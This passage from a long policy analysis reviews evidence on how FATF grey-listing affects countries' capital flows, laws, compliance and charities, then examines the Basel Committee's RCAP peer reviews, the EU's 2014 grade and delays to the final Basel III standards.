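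Lagarda and Verastegui estimated a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the type of inflow. They checked that global share-price volatility, oil prices and American interest rates did not change abruptly at the same time. They also moved the listing dates at random, 500 times, to other quarters in which the FATF issued statements, and found effects close to zero. This makes it unlikely that FATF statements simply tend to fall in bad quarters.

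### When does the loss begin?

Banks can react to a poor mutual evaluation before a country is listed, because the evaluation is published long before the FATF makes its decision. Suppose inflows are 6 per cent of GDP before the evaluation, 5 per cent after it and 4 per cent after the listing. A comparison around the listing date would show a fall of 1 percentage point, although inflows fell by 2 over the whole process. The full fall cannot be attributed to the list, because investors may have reacted to the evaluators' evidence about the country, and might have done so even if the FATF had never published a list.

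Lagarda and Verastegui found signs of such anticipation. When they aligned the data with the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, the fall in capital inflows was 1.6 percentage points rather than 1.4, and the fall in bank payments was 1.6 rather than 1.3. They attribute the remaining jump at the formal listing to banks' automated systems, which they say typically update country ratings only when the FATF publishes its statement.

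Quarterly data are too coarse to confirm this. Monaco joined the list on 28 June 2024, two days before the quarter ended, but a study of this kind counts all of April to June as time on the list. If a country joins in late June, any fall in that quarter must have happened almost entirely before the listing. Such a fall would be evidence of anticipation or of some other problem in the country, but it would be little evidence that a computer system updated when the list was published.

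Anticipation also complicates the results for countries leaving the list. Inflows rose again at removal, but by only 40 to 70 per cent of the earlier fall. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that foreign banks rebuild relationships more slowly than they end them, which is plausible because a bank has to check a new partner from the beginning. But the FATF also announces before removal that a country has substantially completed its plan and will receive a visit. If some banks return at that point, the rise at removal understates the recovery.

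### Which results agree

The studies measured different things, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Measure | Period | Estimated change with listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | Banking activity in tax havens | 2000–2007 | No consistent change |
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received | 2004–2014 | 7–10% lower |
| Morse | Total bank liabilities | 2010–2015 | 14.5% lower |
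| Case-Ruchala and Nance, larger sample | Total bank liabilities | 2010–2015 | 2.9% lower, not significant |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | 2000–2017 | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital inflows | 2000–2024 | Lower by 2.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

If a country again has a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, and its banks owe $6 billion abroad, Morse's estimate implies that they would owe $870 million less after a listing. The larger sample implies $174 million less, though its margin of error includes a fall of up to about $380 million. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate implies that the country would receive $230 million to $260 million less foreign capital of all kinds each quarter. This would be compatible with the larger sample if it lasted for two or three quarters and only part of it came through banks. The fall of $760 million a quarter implied by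 Kida and Paetzold's estimate would be much harder to reconcile with that sample.

Part of that disagreement comes from the length of the window around the listing. With one quarter on each side, Kida and Paetzold's estimate falls to 4.8 per cent of quarterly GDP, and its margin of error, from 1.5 to 8.1 per cent, includes Lagarda and Verastegui's figures. The choice of countries explains less. Lagarda and Verastegui included rich countries, where inflows fell by only 1.2 per cent, but they found a fall of just 2.5 per cent in emerging and developing economies.

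Most of this evidence fits a modest fall in incoming money that lasts a few quarters and is larger in developing countries. The payment data fit this too, since transfers into listed countries fell and transfers out did not. The early studies could easily have missed such an effect in annual figures or in a small group of tax havens. A large and lasting loss in the average listed country looks unlikely, although some countries may well have suffered one. Whether the listing itself caused the modest fall is less certain, because countries tend to be listed around the time other bad news about them arrives.

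Reform may also offset the losses from a listing. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny used the timing of FATF evaluations instead of listings and found that stronger controls reduced trade between countries by 4 per cent, mainly in goods often used for laundering, but raised foreign direct investment by 8 per cent. A country might therefore lose capital when it is listed and attract more once its reforms take effect. A study that averages over many years would combine both effects.

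None of these estimates measures L, the loss that pressure causes a country. Lagarda and Verastegui put the combined effect of lower inflows and higher outflows at 0.65 to 1.1 per cent of annual GDP, but this is a change in capital flows, not a loss of national income. If a company that cannot borrow $1 million abroad borrows it at home at a higher rate, its loss is the extra interest. If it cannot borrow at all, its loss is the profit it would have made with the money. Some of the missing inflow may also have been dirty money that the country is better off without.

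### Data that could settle the dispute

Daily payment records would help most, because they would show whether transfers fell before the evaluation, after it or on the day of the listing. Researchers could combine them with banks' records of when they changed a country's risk rating, closed a correspondent account or began to demand more documents. They could also use these records to test whether a listing automatically triggers extra checks by banks or is a minor entry among hundreds of lists.

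Researchers also need price data, since a bank may keep serving a listed country but charge more, leaving the volume of payments unchanged. Using worldwide data on the cost of cross-border payments, Stebunovs (2025) found in *Clean Money, High Costs?* that money-laundering risk raised costs more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. The same kind of data could show whether fees rise when a country joins the grey list and fall when it leaves.

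Researchers could also compare countries just above and below a FATF threshold for review. A country with 15 poor technical ratings is referred, while one with 14 may not be, although their controls are probably similar. If banks respond to the review or the listing that follows, and not just to the quality of the controls, they should treat the two countries differently. But few countries are this close to the threshold, and some of those with 14 may have avoided a 15th by contesting a rating.

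Britain's change of rules in June 2026 allows another test, because the European Union still requires enhanced due diligence for most grey-listed countries. If payments from Britain to these countries now grow faster than payments from the EU, legal duties probably account for much of the cost of a listing. If there is no difference, either banks were already responding to the FATF's judgement or the list never mattered much to them. Researchers would need payment records from before and after each listing to tell which.

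## 2013–2026: What listed countries changed, and who bore the cost

A listing usually leads a country to pass new laws, whatever it does to capital flows. Writing about *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse (2022) named only four countries that by June 2020 had spent more than three years on the FATF's lists: Iran, North Korea, Syria and Yemen. Iran and North Korea were already under heavy sanctions, so the FATF had little left to threaten them with. It is harder to find out whether the new laws changed what banks, police and criminals did.

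### Why the FATF began to rate results

Before 2013 the FATF's evaluators mainly judged whether a country had the required laws. A government could do well by copying a model statute, and one that wanted to leave a list had good reason to. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, evaluators also rated effectiveness. Morse said in a talk about the book that few international organisations had tried this before, and that experts still disagree about what an effective law looks like.

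The first results were poor. The FATF (2022) brought together the ratings of the 120 jurisdictions with published evaluations at the end of 2021.

| What the evaluators judged | Share of jurisdictions with good ratings |
|---|---|
| Laws, across all 40 Recommendations | 76% (36% in 2012) |
| Laws on identifying the owners of companies | 52% |
| Identifying the owners of companies in practice | 9% |
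| Supervision of banks and other businesses | 10% |
| Preventive checks by banks and other businesses | 3% |

Part of the gap between laws and results comes from timing. A country's laws can be re-rated soon after a reform, but its effectiveness ratings stay the same until its next full evaluation. Monaco's new ratings of December 2024, for example, covered only its laws. But FATF officials did not put the gap down to timing. In 2019 the FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). Lewis complained that many people in the system merely ticked boxes.

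More recent figures are similar. A 2025 FATF report found that nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. The fifth round of evaluations gives more weight to results. The FATF (2025) adopted the round's first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. By June 2026 it had adopted seven, all on its own members, which is too few to update the worldwide percentages.

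### Laws against terrorist financing

The best evidence that listing speeds up lawmaking comes from laws against terrorist financing. In 2001, according to Morse, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to give money to terrorists. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009. The FATF began publishing its current lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws.

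Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries passed such a law. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had one, but only about 25 per cent of the unlisted countries did. Morse also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law, although the first share is only about four times the second. The figures are compatible if "eight times" refers to the chance of passing a law in any given month. About 75 per cent of unlisted countries still had no strong law after 60 months, so with eight times the monthly chance, about 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent, of listed countries would have none.

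The listed countries were probably not just catching up. They had more room to improve, since none of them had a strong law in 2009, but about 80 per cent of the countries that the FATF never listed had no strong law either, and the listed countries overtook them. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than many listed countries.

It is harder to tell from the comparison why governments acted. The FATF treats criminalizing terrorist financing as a core requirement, so a listed country without a strong law could hardly expect to leave the list until it passed one. Governments may have feared losing foreign money or simply wanted to end an embarrassment. Morse found that countries where cross-border banking mattered most passed laws fastest, which suggests that money played a part. Turkey's case is less clear, because the FATF also threatened to suspend its membership.

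Foreign banks' lending in the Philippines hardly changed when the FATF first grey-listed the country, but it fell sharply after the FATF threatened a more serious listing. Sending remittances became more expensive, and the remittance industry, on which many Filipino families depend, lobbied for reform. The country passed a law against terrorist financing in 2012. Banks in Thailand also supported new legislation, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022).

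The Philippines was on one FATF list or another for most of the years from 2000 to 2025, and usually left after passing a new law, according to IBON's *PH exits FATF grey list*. One of those laws dealt with casinos. The country's returns to the list suggest that it often did what was needed to get off and then stopped. But the FATF's standards also became more demanding over this period, so a return did not necessarily mean that the earlier reforms had failed.

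### Asking for an anonymous company

Laws are easy to count, but few researchers have observed how the businesses they cover behave. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test an important rule about shell companies. A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property, so a criminal can use it to hide money if nobody knows who controls it. The FATF therefore requires that the authorities be able to find the real owner, which is possible only if the firms that set up shell companies check who their customers are.

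For *Global Shell Games*, the three researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants of different nationalities who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. In each email, the consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers judged compliance mainly by whether the firm asked for government-issued photo identification. They varied the customer's apparent risk at random, so a difference in the replies could not simply reflect which firms received which email.

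Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey followed the rules significantly more often than firms in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States, according to IFC Review's *Global Shell Games*. In the United States, 9.2 per cent of the emails produced an offer that broke the rules, so a buyer would have needed about 11 attempts on average to get one, compared with about 12 internationally. The American figure counts every email, including those to the many law firms that refused or never replied, so the rate among firms willing to deal with the customer was higher. For example, if only 30 of 100 firms are willing and nine of them break the rules, the rate is 9 per cent of all firms but 30 per cent of the willing ones.

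When an email offered to pay extra for breaking the rules, far fewer firms asked for certified identity documents. Emails that suggested links to terrorism received fewer replies and fewer offers of anonymous companies, so firms did not ignore risk altogether.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a reminder of the law would help, using 2,161 of these requests sent to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Some emails mentioned the international rules, some warned of penalties and some appealed to proper conduct. Overall, the reminders made little difference, but firms in tax havens did respond to them.

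The researchers also compared firms' behaviour with the FATF's grades for their countries. Grades on two relevant Recommendations did not predict how firms behaved, and grades on a third, which covers company ownership, explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. This evidence against the FATF's grading is weaker because 158 of 162 countries had one of the two lowest grades on one of the Recommendations, which left too little variation to predict much. The grades also came from the earlier round of evaluations, which judged mainly laws, so the comparison cannot show whether the newer effectiveness ratings predict behaviour better.

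The tax havens' good performance is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can change conduct. Findley, Gullo and colleagues combined the experiment with a record of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 most offshore centres had weaker rules than large economies, but by 2015 many had stricter ones. Large countries had pressed them much harder than they pressed one another, and the havens' firms then behaved better in the experiment. The pressure may not have caused the better conduct, because havens may also supervise these firms more closely, whereas in many countries anyone can set up and sell companies.

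The same researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a pool of more than 6,000 firms. By then, rules on company ownership had become stricter around the world, but the initial results showed no improvement in compliance and possibly a decline. A small decline could reflect the change in the pool of firms, but some improvement should have been visible if the stricter rules had greatly changed behaviour.

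### Asking for a bank account

Banks face closer supervision than firms that sell companies, and stand to lose more if they break the rules. To test whether banks comply, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world for corporate accounts. Some of the companies' profiles suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others were innocuous. A bank following the rules should have examined the riskier customers more closely.

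The banks replied to high-risk and low-risk customers, offered them accounts and properly identified their owners at much the same rates. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, so greed does not explain the result. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank employees follow routines, sending the usual reply to an enquiry without weighing the customer's risk or value.

The email experiments measure the first stage of a bank's checks, not how much dirty money gets through. A bank that replies may still examine the company carefully before opening an account, and an employee who doesn't reply may be suspicious or too busy. The experiments also don't rule out Morse's theory that banks avoid listed countries, since a bank's computer system can flag every payment from a country without anybody weighing the risk. But such a bank may refuse honest customers in a listed country while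 accepting a suspicious company from an unlisted one.

### Surface compliance in Africa

In *Regulating and Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2021), Azinge-Egbiri raises the concern of surface compliance in African countries, meaning that governments pass the laws demanded of them but do little to apply them. A legal study like this can explain why laws remain unused, but it cannot measure how much laundering they fail to stop.

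Uganda's government committed to reform in February 2014, set up a financial intelligence unit and passed laws on money laundering and terrorism between 2015 and 2017. The FATF removed the country from the list in November 2017 but listed it again in February 2020, according to U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. The second listing followed from deficiencies found in Uganda's mutual evaluation, which had given the country failing grades on 21 of the 40 Recommendations.

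Some of these governments may be trying to comply rather than pretending to. Senegal struggled with its action plan partly because it lacked trained staff and the money to train more, and because many people there pay in cash, which leaves no bank record. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found that a country's wealth and size were the main influences on its compliance, probably because much of the cost is fixed. A $5 million computer system is a minor expense for a large economy, but a small, poor state might have to choose between it and a hospital.

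Some African countries did more than pass laws. Mauritius, which was grey-listed in 2020, created a compulsory register of company owners and penalised businesses that broke the rules. South Africa set aside 14 billion rand, about $740 million, for agencies that fight financial crime. These steps suggest more serious reform, though a register is useful only if its entries are true, and a larger budget does not guarantee more convictions.

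### Terrorism after a listing

If controls on terrorist financing work, they should eventually reduce terrorism, which is easier to count than money laundering. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, published in 2025, gives preliminary results from doctoral research on whether an FATF listing was associated with terrorist attacks, deaths and injuries three years later in countries around the world. The analysis controlled for past attacks, the type of government, remittances and other influences. Terrorism was still rising three years after listing, and the result was statistically significant in seven of eight versions of the model.

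This does not mean that listing causes terrorism or that the reforms failed. Suppose a country has 60 attacks in the year it joins the list, and a growing insurgency would raise that to 100 three years later. If new controls prevent 20 of those attacks, the country will still have 80, more than at the start. Adjusting for past attacks makes it less likely that a study will wrongly blame listing for the increase, but it cannot fully account for a conflict that is about to get worse.

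Morse reports a seemingly opposite pattern, in which countries have fewer attacks and deaths after they adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing. Morse does not claim that the laws are the cause, since a government worried enough to pass one is probably also hiring police and arresting suspects. Both findings can be true, because many countries pass such a law without being listed, and a listed country may have problems that no financial law can solve.

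There is also reason to expect only a small effect. Al-Jarani's 2017 article *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* cites a study of 40 terrorist cells in Europe, in which three-quarters of the planned attacks cost less than $10,000. Much of terrorists' money is also lawful until they spend it, so a bank looking for criminal proceeds may see nothing unusual. Financial controls are more likely to stop an expensive operation such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost between $300,000 and $500,000. The hijackers received most of this money through ordinary bank transfers.

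### When a bank closes the account

Some of the system's costs fall on people who have never laundered money. Suppose a New York bank earns $150,000 a year from the account of a small Caribbean bank. Checking payments costs it $60,000, and a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million fine costs it another $50,000 on average, which leaves an expected profit of $40,000. If closer checks double the cost of checking to $120,000, the bank expects to lose $20,000 a year and closes the account, even though it has found no dirty money.

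This is de-risking in its simplest form. The New York bank saves $20,000, but importers in the Caribbean must find another way to pay for food and fuel, and families may pay more to receive money from relatives abroad. The bank has no reason to count these costs, and the fines it fears are large. In 2021, authorities imposed close to $2 billion in penalties for failures in money-laundering controls. Standard Chartered alone has been fined $1.1 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions.

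The number of correspondent banking relationships fell considerably in the 2010s and early 2020s, according to Morse. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks were left with one regional bank, which could charge more because it had no competitors. For a time, no international bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

It is hard to say how much of this the FATF caused. Banks also had to meet new capital and liquidity rules after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and some small markets had become unprofitable. A general fall in correspondent accounts cannot be blamed on the grey list unless accounts fell faster in listed countries than elsewhere. The wider rules on checking customers may matter more than the list, because they apply to every country. Al-Jarani argues that poor countries can afford neither the controls nor the penalties for going without them.

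### Aid agencies and charities

An aid agency working in a war zone often has to send money to places that banks try to avoid. Sanctions add a legal risk because they forbid making money available, directly or indirectly, to listed terrorists. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, for example, people under international terrorism sanctions controlled its central bank. A charity paying local staff or taxes could not easily be sure that none of its money would reach those people.

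Governments can also deliberately use the rules against charities. FATF Recommendation 8 asks them to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorists, and a government can present restrictions on its critics as compliance. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction that also let the interior minister suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. The FATF's demand for reform gave the government a convenient justification for this power, although the FATF had not asked for it.

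In 2021 the FATF began a review of the unintended consequences of its standards, including de-risking, the exclusion of poor people from banking and the undue targeting of charities. In 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 to call for measures focused on the organisations at risk, in proportion to that risk. It has strengthened its standards on financial inclusion, and in 2024 it made most of the least developed countries less likely to be listed. FIN-FSA explains that the FATF, in its grey-list statements, tells countries not to cut off whole classes of customers.

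The most concrete change came in June 2026, when the FATF added a humanitarian exemption to Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorists' assets. The exemption follows two United Nations Security Council resolutions and covers money, goods and services for humanitarian aid and basic human needs. Once a country has written it into law, a bank can process a payment for food or medicine without breaching these sanctions, even if a sanctioned group might indirectly benefit.

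The exemption addresses the legal risk but does not make the payment profitable. The New York bank in the example might expect a smaller fine, but it would still have to spend money finding out whether the payment was really for aid. The FATF's appeals to spare remittances and charities have the same limitation, because banks that follow them still pay for the extra checks themselves. A government that wanted these accounts to stay open could share that cost or promise not to fine a bank that had made reasonable checks.

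### New laws, working controls and less crime

People who call the lists a success or a failure are often judging different outcomes. A country may pass a law requiring banks to identify the owners of companies, the kind of change Morse measured. The law has an effect only if banks actually ask for the documents, which the experiments tested. Even then, crime may not fall. If the chance of detection in the country's banks rises from 10 to 40 per cent, launderers may move to a neighbouring country, buy cryptocurrency or use hawala, an informal system in which brokers settle debts among themselves without moving money through a bank.

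There is strong evidence that listing leads countries to pass new laws, mixed evidence that it leads to working controls, and very little evidence that it reduces crime. Zerden points out that Morse did not test whether the lists reduced illicit flows and calls this a crucial subject for further research. The FATF is now paying more attention to how much criminal money countries seize. This measure is closer to the purpose of the system than a count of laws, but seizures can rise either because policing has improved or because there is more dirty money.

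## 2012–2026: Basel Committee members grade one another's rules

The Basel Committee has no equivalent of the grey list, and for most of its history it did not check whether its members followed the standards they had agreed to. Each member turned the standards into domestic rules as it saw fit. The IMF and the World Bank looked at bank supervision as part of their wider reviews of financial systems. American supervisors were wary of formal peer reviews in the 1990s.

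The financial crisis of 2007–2009 changed members' minds. Some large banks had reported adequate capital ratios shortly before they failed or needed rescuing. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, recall that people seriously questioned whether the ratios were valid. A ratio depends on national rules as well as on the bank. If one country weights mortgages at 50 per cent and another at 25 per cent, two identical banks will report different ratios, so investors cannot rely on the ratios to compare how safe banks are.

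In 2010 the committee agreed on Basel III, a stricter set of standards that also covered banks' supply of ready cash. In 2012 it created the RCAP to show markets and other governments that members were applying these standards as agreed. According to Das and Byres, some members thought the reviews too mechanical, and others resisted particular standards as the crisis receded and banks complained of the burden.

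### From self-report to grade

The RCAP has two main parts. Members regularly report which standards they have adopted, and teams of foreign officials review whether the adopted rules match the Basel text. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the review process, which takes about a year.

The country first fills in a questionnaire comparing its rules with the Basel text. The committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and the secretariat adds experts, typically six for a review of risk weights. The leader and the country then agree on a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60 per cent of the assets of all the country's banks subject to the standard.

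The experts go through the rules line by line. One marks every provision that might be weaker than the Basel text, and a second removes those that differ only in wording. The team then tests whether each remaining gap is material, mainly by estimating how much it changes the sample banks' reported ratios.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the Basel rules, which gives a ratio of 10 per cent. Small-business loans account for €20 billion of those weighted assets, and the bank's home country lets it multiply that figure by 0.8. Its risk-weighted assets fall to €96 billion and its ratio rises to 10.4 per cent, although neither its capital nor its loans have changed. Some gaps, such as a missing rule on how managers must oversee the bank's own risk models, have no such measurable effect, so the team judges them by experience. It also considers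 whether a gap that is harmless now could become important within three years.

The country sees the draft findings and can still amend its rules. Amendments count if they are final by a cut-off date, usually two and a half to three months before publication. If a country needs slightly longer to make a substantial improvement, the committee can postpone the report, usually by no more than three months.

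A separate review team checks that the proposed grades are proportionate to the gaps. The country or either team can take a dispute to the Peer Review Board, which includes the committee's chair and secretary general, but most cases should not need it. The committee then meets to approve the report, which it publishes with the country's reply. The country may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. If the other members cannot reach consensus, the report records the minority's view in a footnote. This gives a country's allies less power than they have in the FATF, where a single member can in principle block a listing.

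| Grade | Combined effect of the remaining gaps on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant (until October 2025, "materially non-compliant") | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The committee renamed the "materially non-compliant" grade because readers could confuse it with the lowest one. The new name also sounds milder, though it still means that the gaps have a significant effect. Each part of the rules gets its own grade, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the worst of these.

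Reviewers examine the rules but, unlike the FATF's evaluators, do not check whether supervisors enforce them or banks follow them. Such a review would probably have missed the forbearance that kept Japanese banks' capital ratios up in the 1990s.

### More than 1,400 deviations

In the first round of reviews, which ended in 2016, the teams found more than 1,200 deviations in members' capital rules. Members corrected most of them before the reports came out, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020). Another set of reviews covered the rule that banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Those teams found over 200 deviations, and members corrected the vast majority.

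| Rules reviewed | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 15 members | 3 members | 9 members, all in the EU and graded together |
| Cash for 30 days | 16 members | 11 members | None |

Few international bodies that cannot impose sanctions have seen so many legal changes in so short a time. The timing suggests that the reviews caused many of them, since a correction improved the published grade only if the country made it before the cut-off date. Some countries kept changing their rules after they were graded. Japan received the top grade in 2012 and later introduced rules on capital buffers that the first review team had found missing, as the Basel Committee (2016) reported after a second review.

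The totals are a poorer guide to how much safer banks became, because a count of deviations gives an imprecise definition the same weight as an exemption worth billions of euros. Many deviations were probably oversights that officials could fix by redrafting a paragraph, at little cost to any bank. A harder test of peer review is how a government responds when it has broken the standard on purpose.

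### The EU's grade in 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, which covered the nine member states that then sat on the committee. The committee graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest grade. Of the 14 parts it assessed, eight were compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The United States received "largely compliant" the same day, and every other member reviewed by then had been found compliant.

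Three EU rules did most of the damage.

The first was a discount on loans to small and medium-sized businesses. Basel III raised the capital that banks had to hold from 8 to 10.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, including a new buffer. The EU let banks multiply the risk-weighted amount of these loans by 0.7619, which cancelled the increase because 10.5 times 0.7619 is 8.

Another rule concerned government debt. Under Basel, large banks that use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans are supposed to model nearly all of them. The EU let banks permanently leave some exposures out of their models. Banks could then apply a standard risk weight of zero to many loans to governments, so they didn't have to hold any capital against those loans.

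The EU's treatment of derivatives received the lowest grade. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of fuel. Suppose an airline is due to pay a bank €50 million under such a contract. If the airline's finances weaken, the contract becomes less valuable to the bank even before the airline misses a payment. The Basel rules require banks to hold capital against this kind of loss, known as credit valuation adjustment, but the EU exempted contracts with many non-financial companies and public bodies.

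*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes these choices to politics. Legislators wanted banks to keep lending to companies and to struggling member states. They could have limited the concessions to smaller banks without breaking the standard, since Basel applies only to internationally active ones, but the EU wanted one set of rules for all its banks.

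The EU's grade could have been worse. Assessors had also marked down its definition of capital in a preliminary review in 2012, partly because of how it treated banks' insurance subsidiaries. By 2014 they had raised that part to "largely compliant", apparently because EU negotiators had persuaded them that the effect was smaller than they first thought. Assessors have to judge how much a departure from the Basel rules matters, and a large jurisdiction has many experts who can argue with them.

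### Brussels replies

The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) called the review programme a welcome contribution but disputed how serious the deviations were. Even with the deviations corrected, all 20 banks in the sample held far more capital than the minimum. The Commission also noted that the Basel Committee was about to revise its own rules on credit valuation adjustment. Legislators had introduced the small-business discount so that small firms could keep borrowing.

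Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were angrier. Bruegel quotes them describing the committee as "working without legitimacy and without any transparency" and insisting that it could not change democratic decisions. The committee had no power to change them, and the G20's leaders, including those of the largest EU states, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III. Still, the members of parliament had a point about who should decide, because accepting somewhat weaker banks in exchange for cheaper credit for small firms is a political choice. But foreign lenders, who have no vote on that choice, would share the losses if a large EU bank failed.

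*EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (The Global Treasurer, 2014) reported that the credit rating agency Fitch expected full compliance to be hard because it would require changes to EU law. Bruegel suggested that the European Central Bank, which had just become the supervisor of the euro area's banks, could act more quickly than lawmakers by demanding extra capital or publishing what each bank's ratio would be under the full Basel rules.

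The EU reported on its follow-up work every March from 2016 to 2019, but the committee's list of reviews shows no new grade for the EU's capital rules. An impact assessment by the European Commission (2021) describes the small-business discount as still in force, for loans of up to €2.5 million. The RCAP did not oblige other members to restrict EU banks or charge them more in the meantime.

### The final standards miss their date

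In December 2017 the committee's oversight body endorsed the last part of Basel III. Its best-known element is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at €60 billion and the standard weights put them at €100 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8 per cent, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. Another standard, finalised in 2019, covers market risk, the risk of losses on the bonds, shares and derivatives that banks trade.

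Members were supposed to apply all this from January 2022. During the Covid-19 pandemic they moved the date to 1 January 2023, with the floor rising in steps until 2028. Three of the most important banking jurisdictions missed the new date.

The United States did not publish its main proposal until 2023, and banks fought it. In March 2026 American regulators withdrew it and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The earlier version could have raised banks' capital requirements by 20 per cent, whereas the new one would lower them by about 5 per cent (CFi.CN, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). The regulators also rejected the output floor (Wilkes, *Europe’s next chore*, 2026) and set no start date for the new package (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). The Federal Reserve scheduled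 its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

The EU has applied everything except the market-risk standard since January 2025. The European Commission postponed that standard twice, until January 2027, and then had no legal power to postpone it again. The standard will start then, but under a regulation the Commission adopted in June 2026, any bank that would need more capital may apply a multiplier that brings its requirement back to the old level (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements*, 2026). If a bank's requirement would rise from €1 billion to €1.25 billion, its multiplier is 0.8 and it still needs €1 billion. The arrangement lasts until the end of 2029, unless the European Parliament or the member states veto it.

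The Commission wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, had also announced a delay in January 2025, moving the start of its own rules to 1 January 2027 to allow time for American plans to become clearer.

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
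|---|---|
| United States | Final rules close to adoption, with lower overall requirements than before |
| European Union | All but market risk in force; market-risk rules due in January 2027 with any increase cancelled |
| United Kingdom | Rules due in January 2027 |

The committee's members still unanimously reaffirmed in November 2024 that they expected to implement Basel III in full and as soon as possible, according to Markets Media's *Committee Expects to Implement Basel III in Full* (2024). By 30 September 2026, 47 per cent of member jurisdictions had put all the final standards into effect, according to the Basel Committee.

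| Standard | Share of members where it was in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustment | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | More than 40% |

These percentages count jurisdictions, so Singapore weighs as much as the United States. They also leave out Russia, which has not updated its figures since 2021. Nearly all the other members have told their banks to apply the standards by April 2027.

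The committee does not plan to publish its grades for the EU's and the United States' final risk-weight rules until the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the deadline and more than 14 years after it last graded their capital rules. Its review of their rules on the leverage ratio, a simpler check that ignores risk weights, is due in the second quarter of 2027.

The committee will now automatically list a member as non-compliant if it has not published final rules by 1 January 2028, until it does. This gives the United States a reason to finish its rules but not to make them compliant, because publishing any final version changes the grade to "to be determined". The full review will assess the content. The EU's multiplier will still be in effect on 1 January 2028, so assessors should treat it as a deviation. The United States could also receive a low grade for lacking an output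 floor, unless the assessors decide that the floor does not apply to its system.

### Should strict rules make up for lax ones?

American banks argue that the whole method is unfair to their country. Carney (2025), in *Modernizing the Basel Committee’s RCAP*, made this argument for the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group. American regulators demand more than the Basel minimum in several ways, such as annual stress tests for large banks and a larger surcharge for the biggest ones. Carney wants reviewers to look at the total capital a country requires and give credit for these extras.

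The association's best example is securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells claims on the payments. The Basel rules relied partly on credit ratings to set how much capital banks needed against these claims. After the crisis, Congress barred American regulators from using ratings, so they designed their own formula. They found that the formula required more capital on average, but in 2014 the committee graded this part of the American rules "materially non-compliant".

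The committee's handbook rejects the broader request. It treats stricter national rules as compliant but does not let them offset a deviation elsewhere. One good reason is that banks hold different mixes of loans. A country might require 12 per cent capital instead of 8 but cut the weight on property loans from 100 to 50 per cent. Two banks there might each have €100 billion of loans, with all their other loans weighted at 100 per cent.

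| | Property loans | Capital required under Basel | Capital required nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | €10 billion | €8 billion | €11.4 billion |
| Bank B | €80 billion | €8 billion | €7.2 billion |
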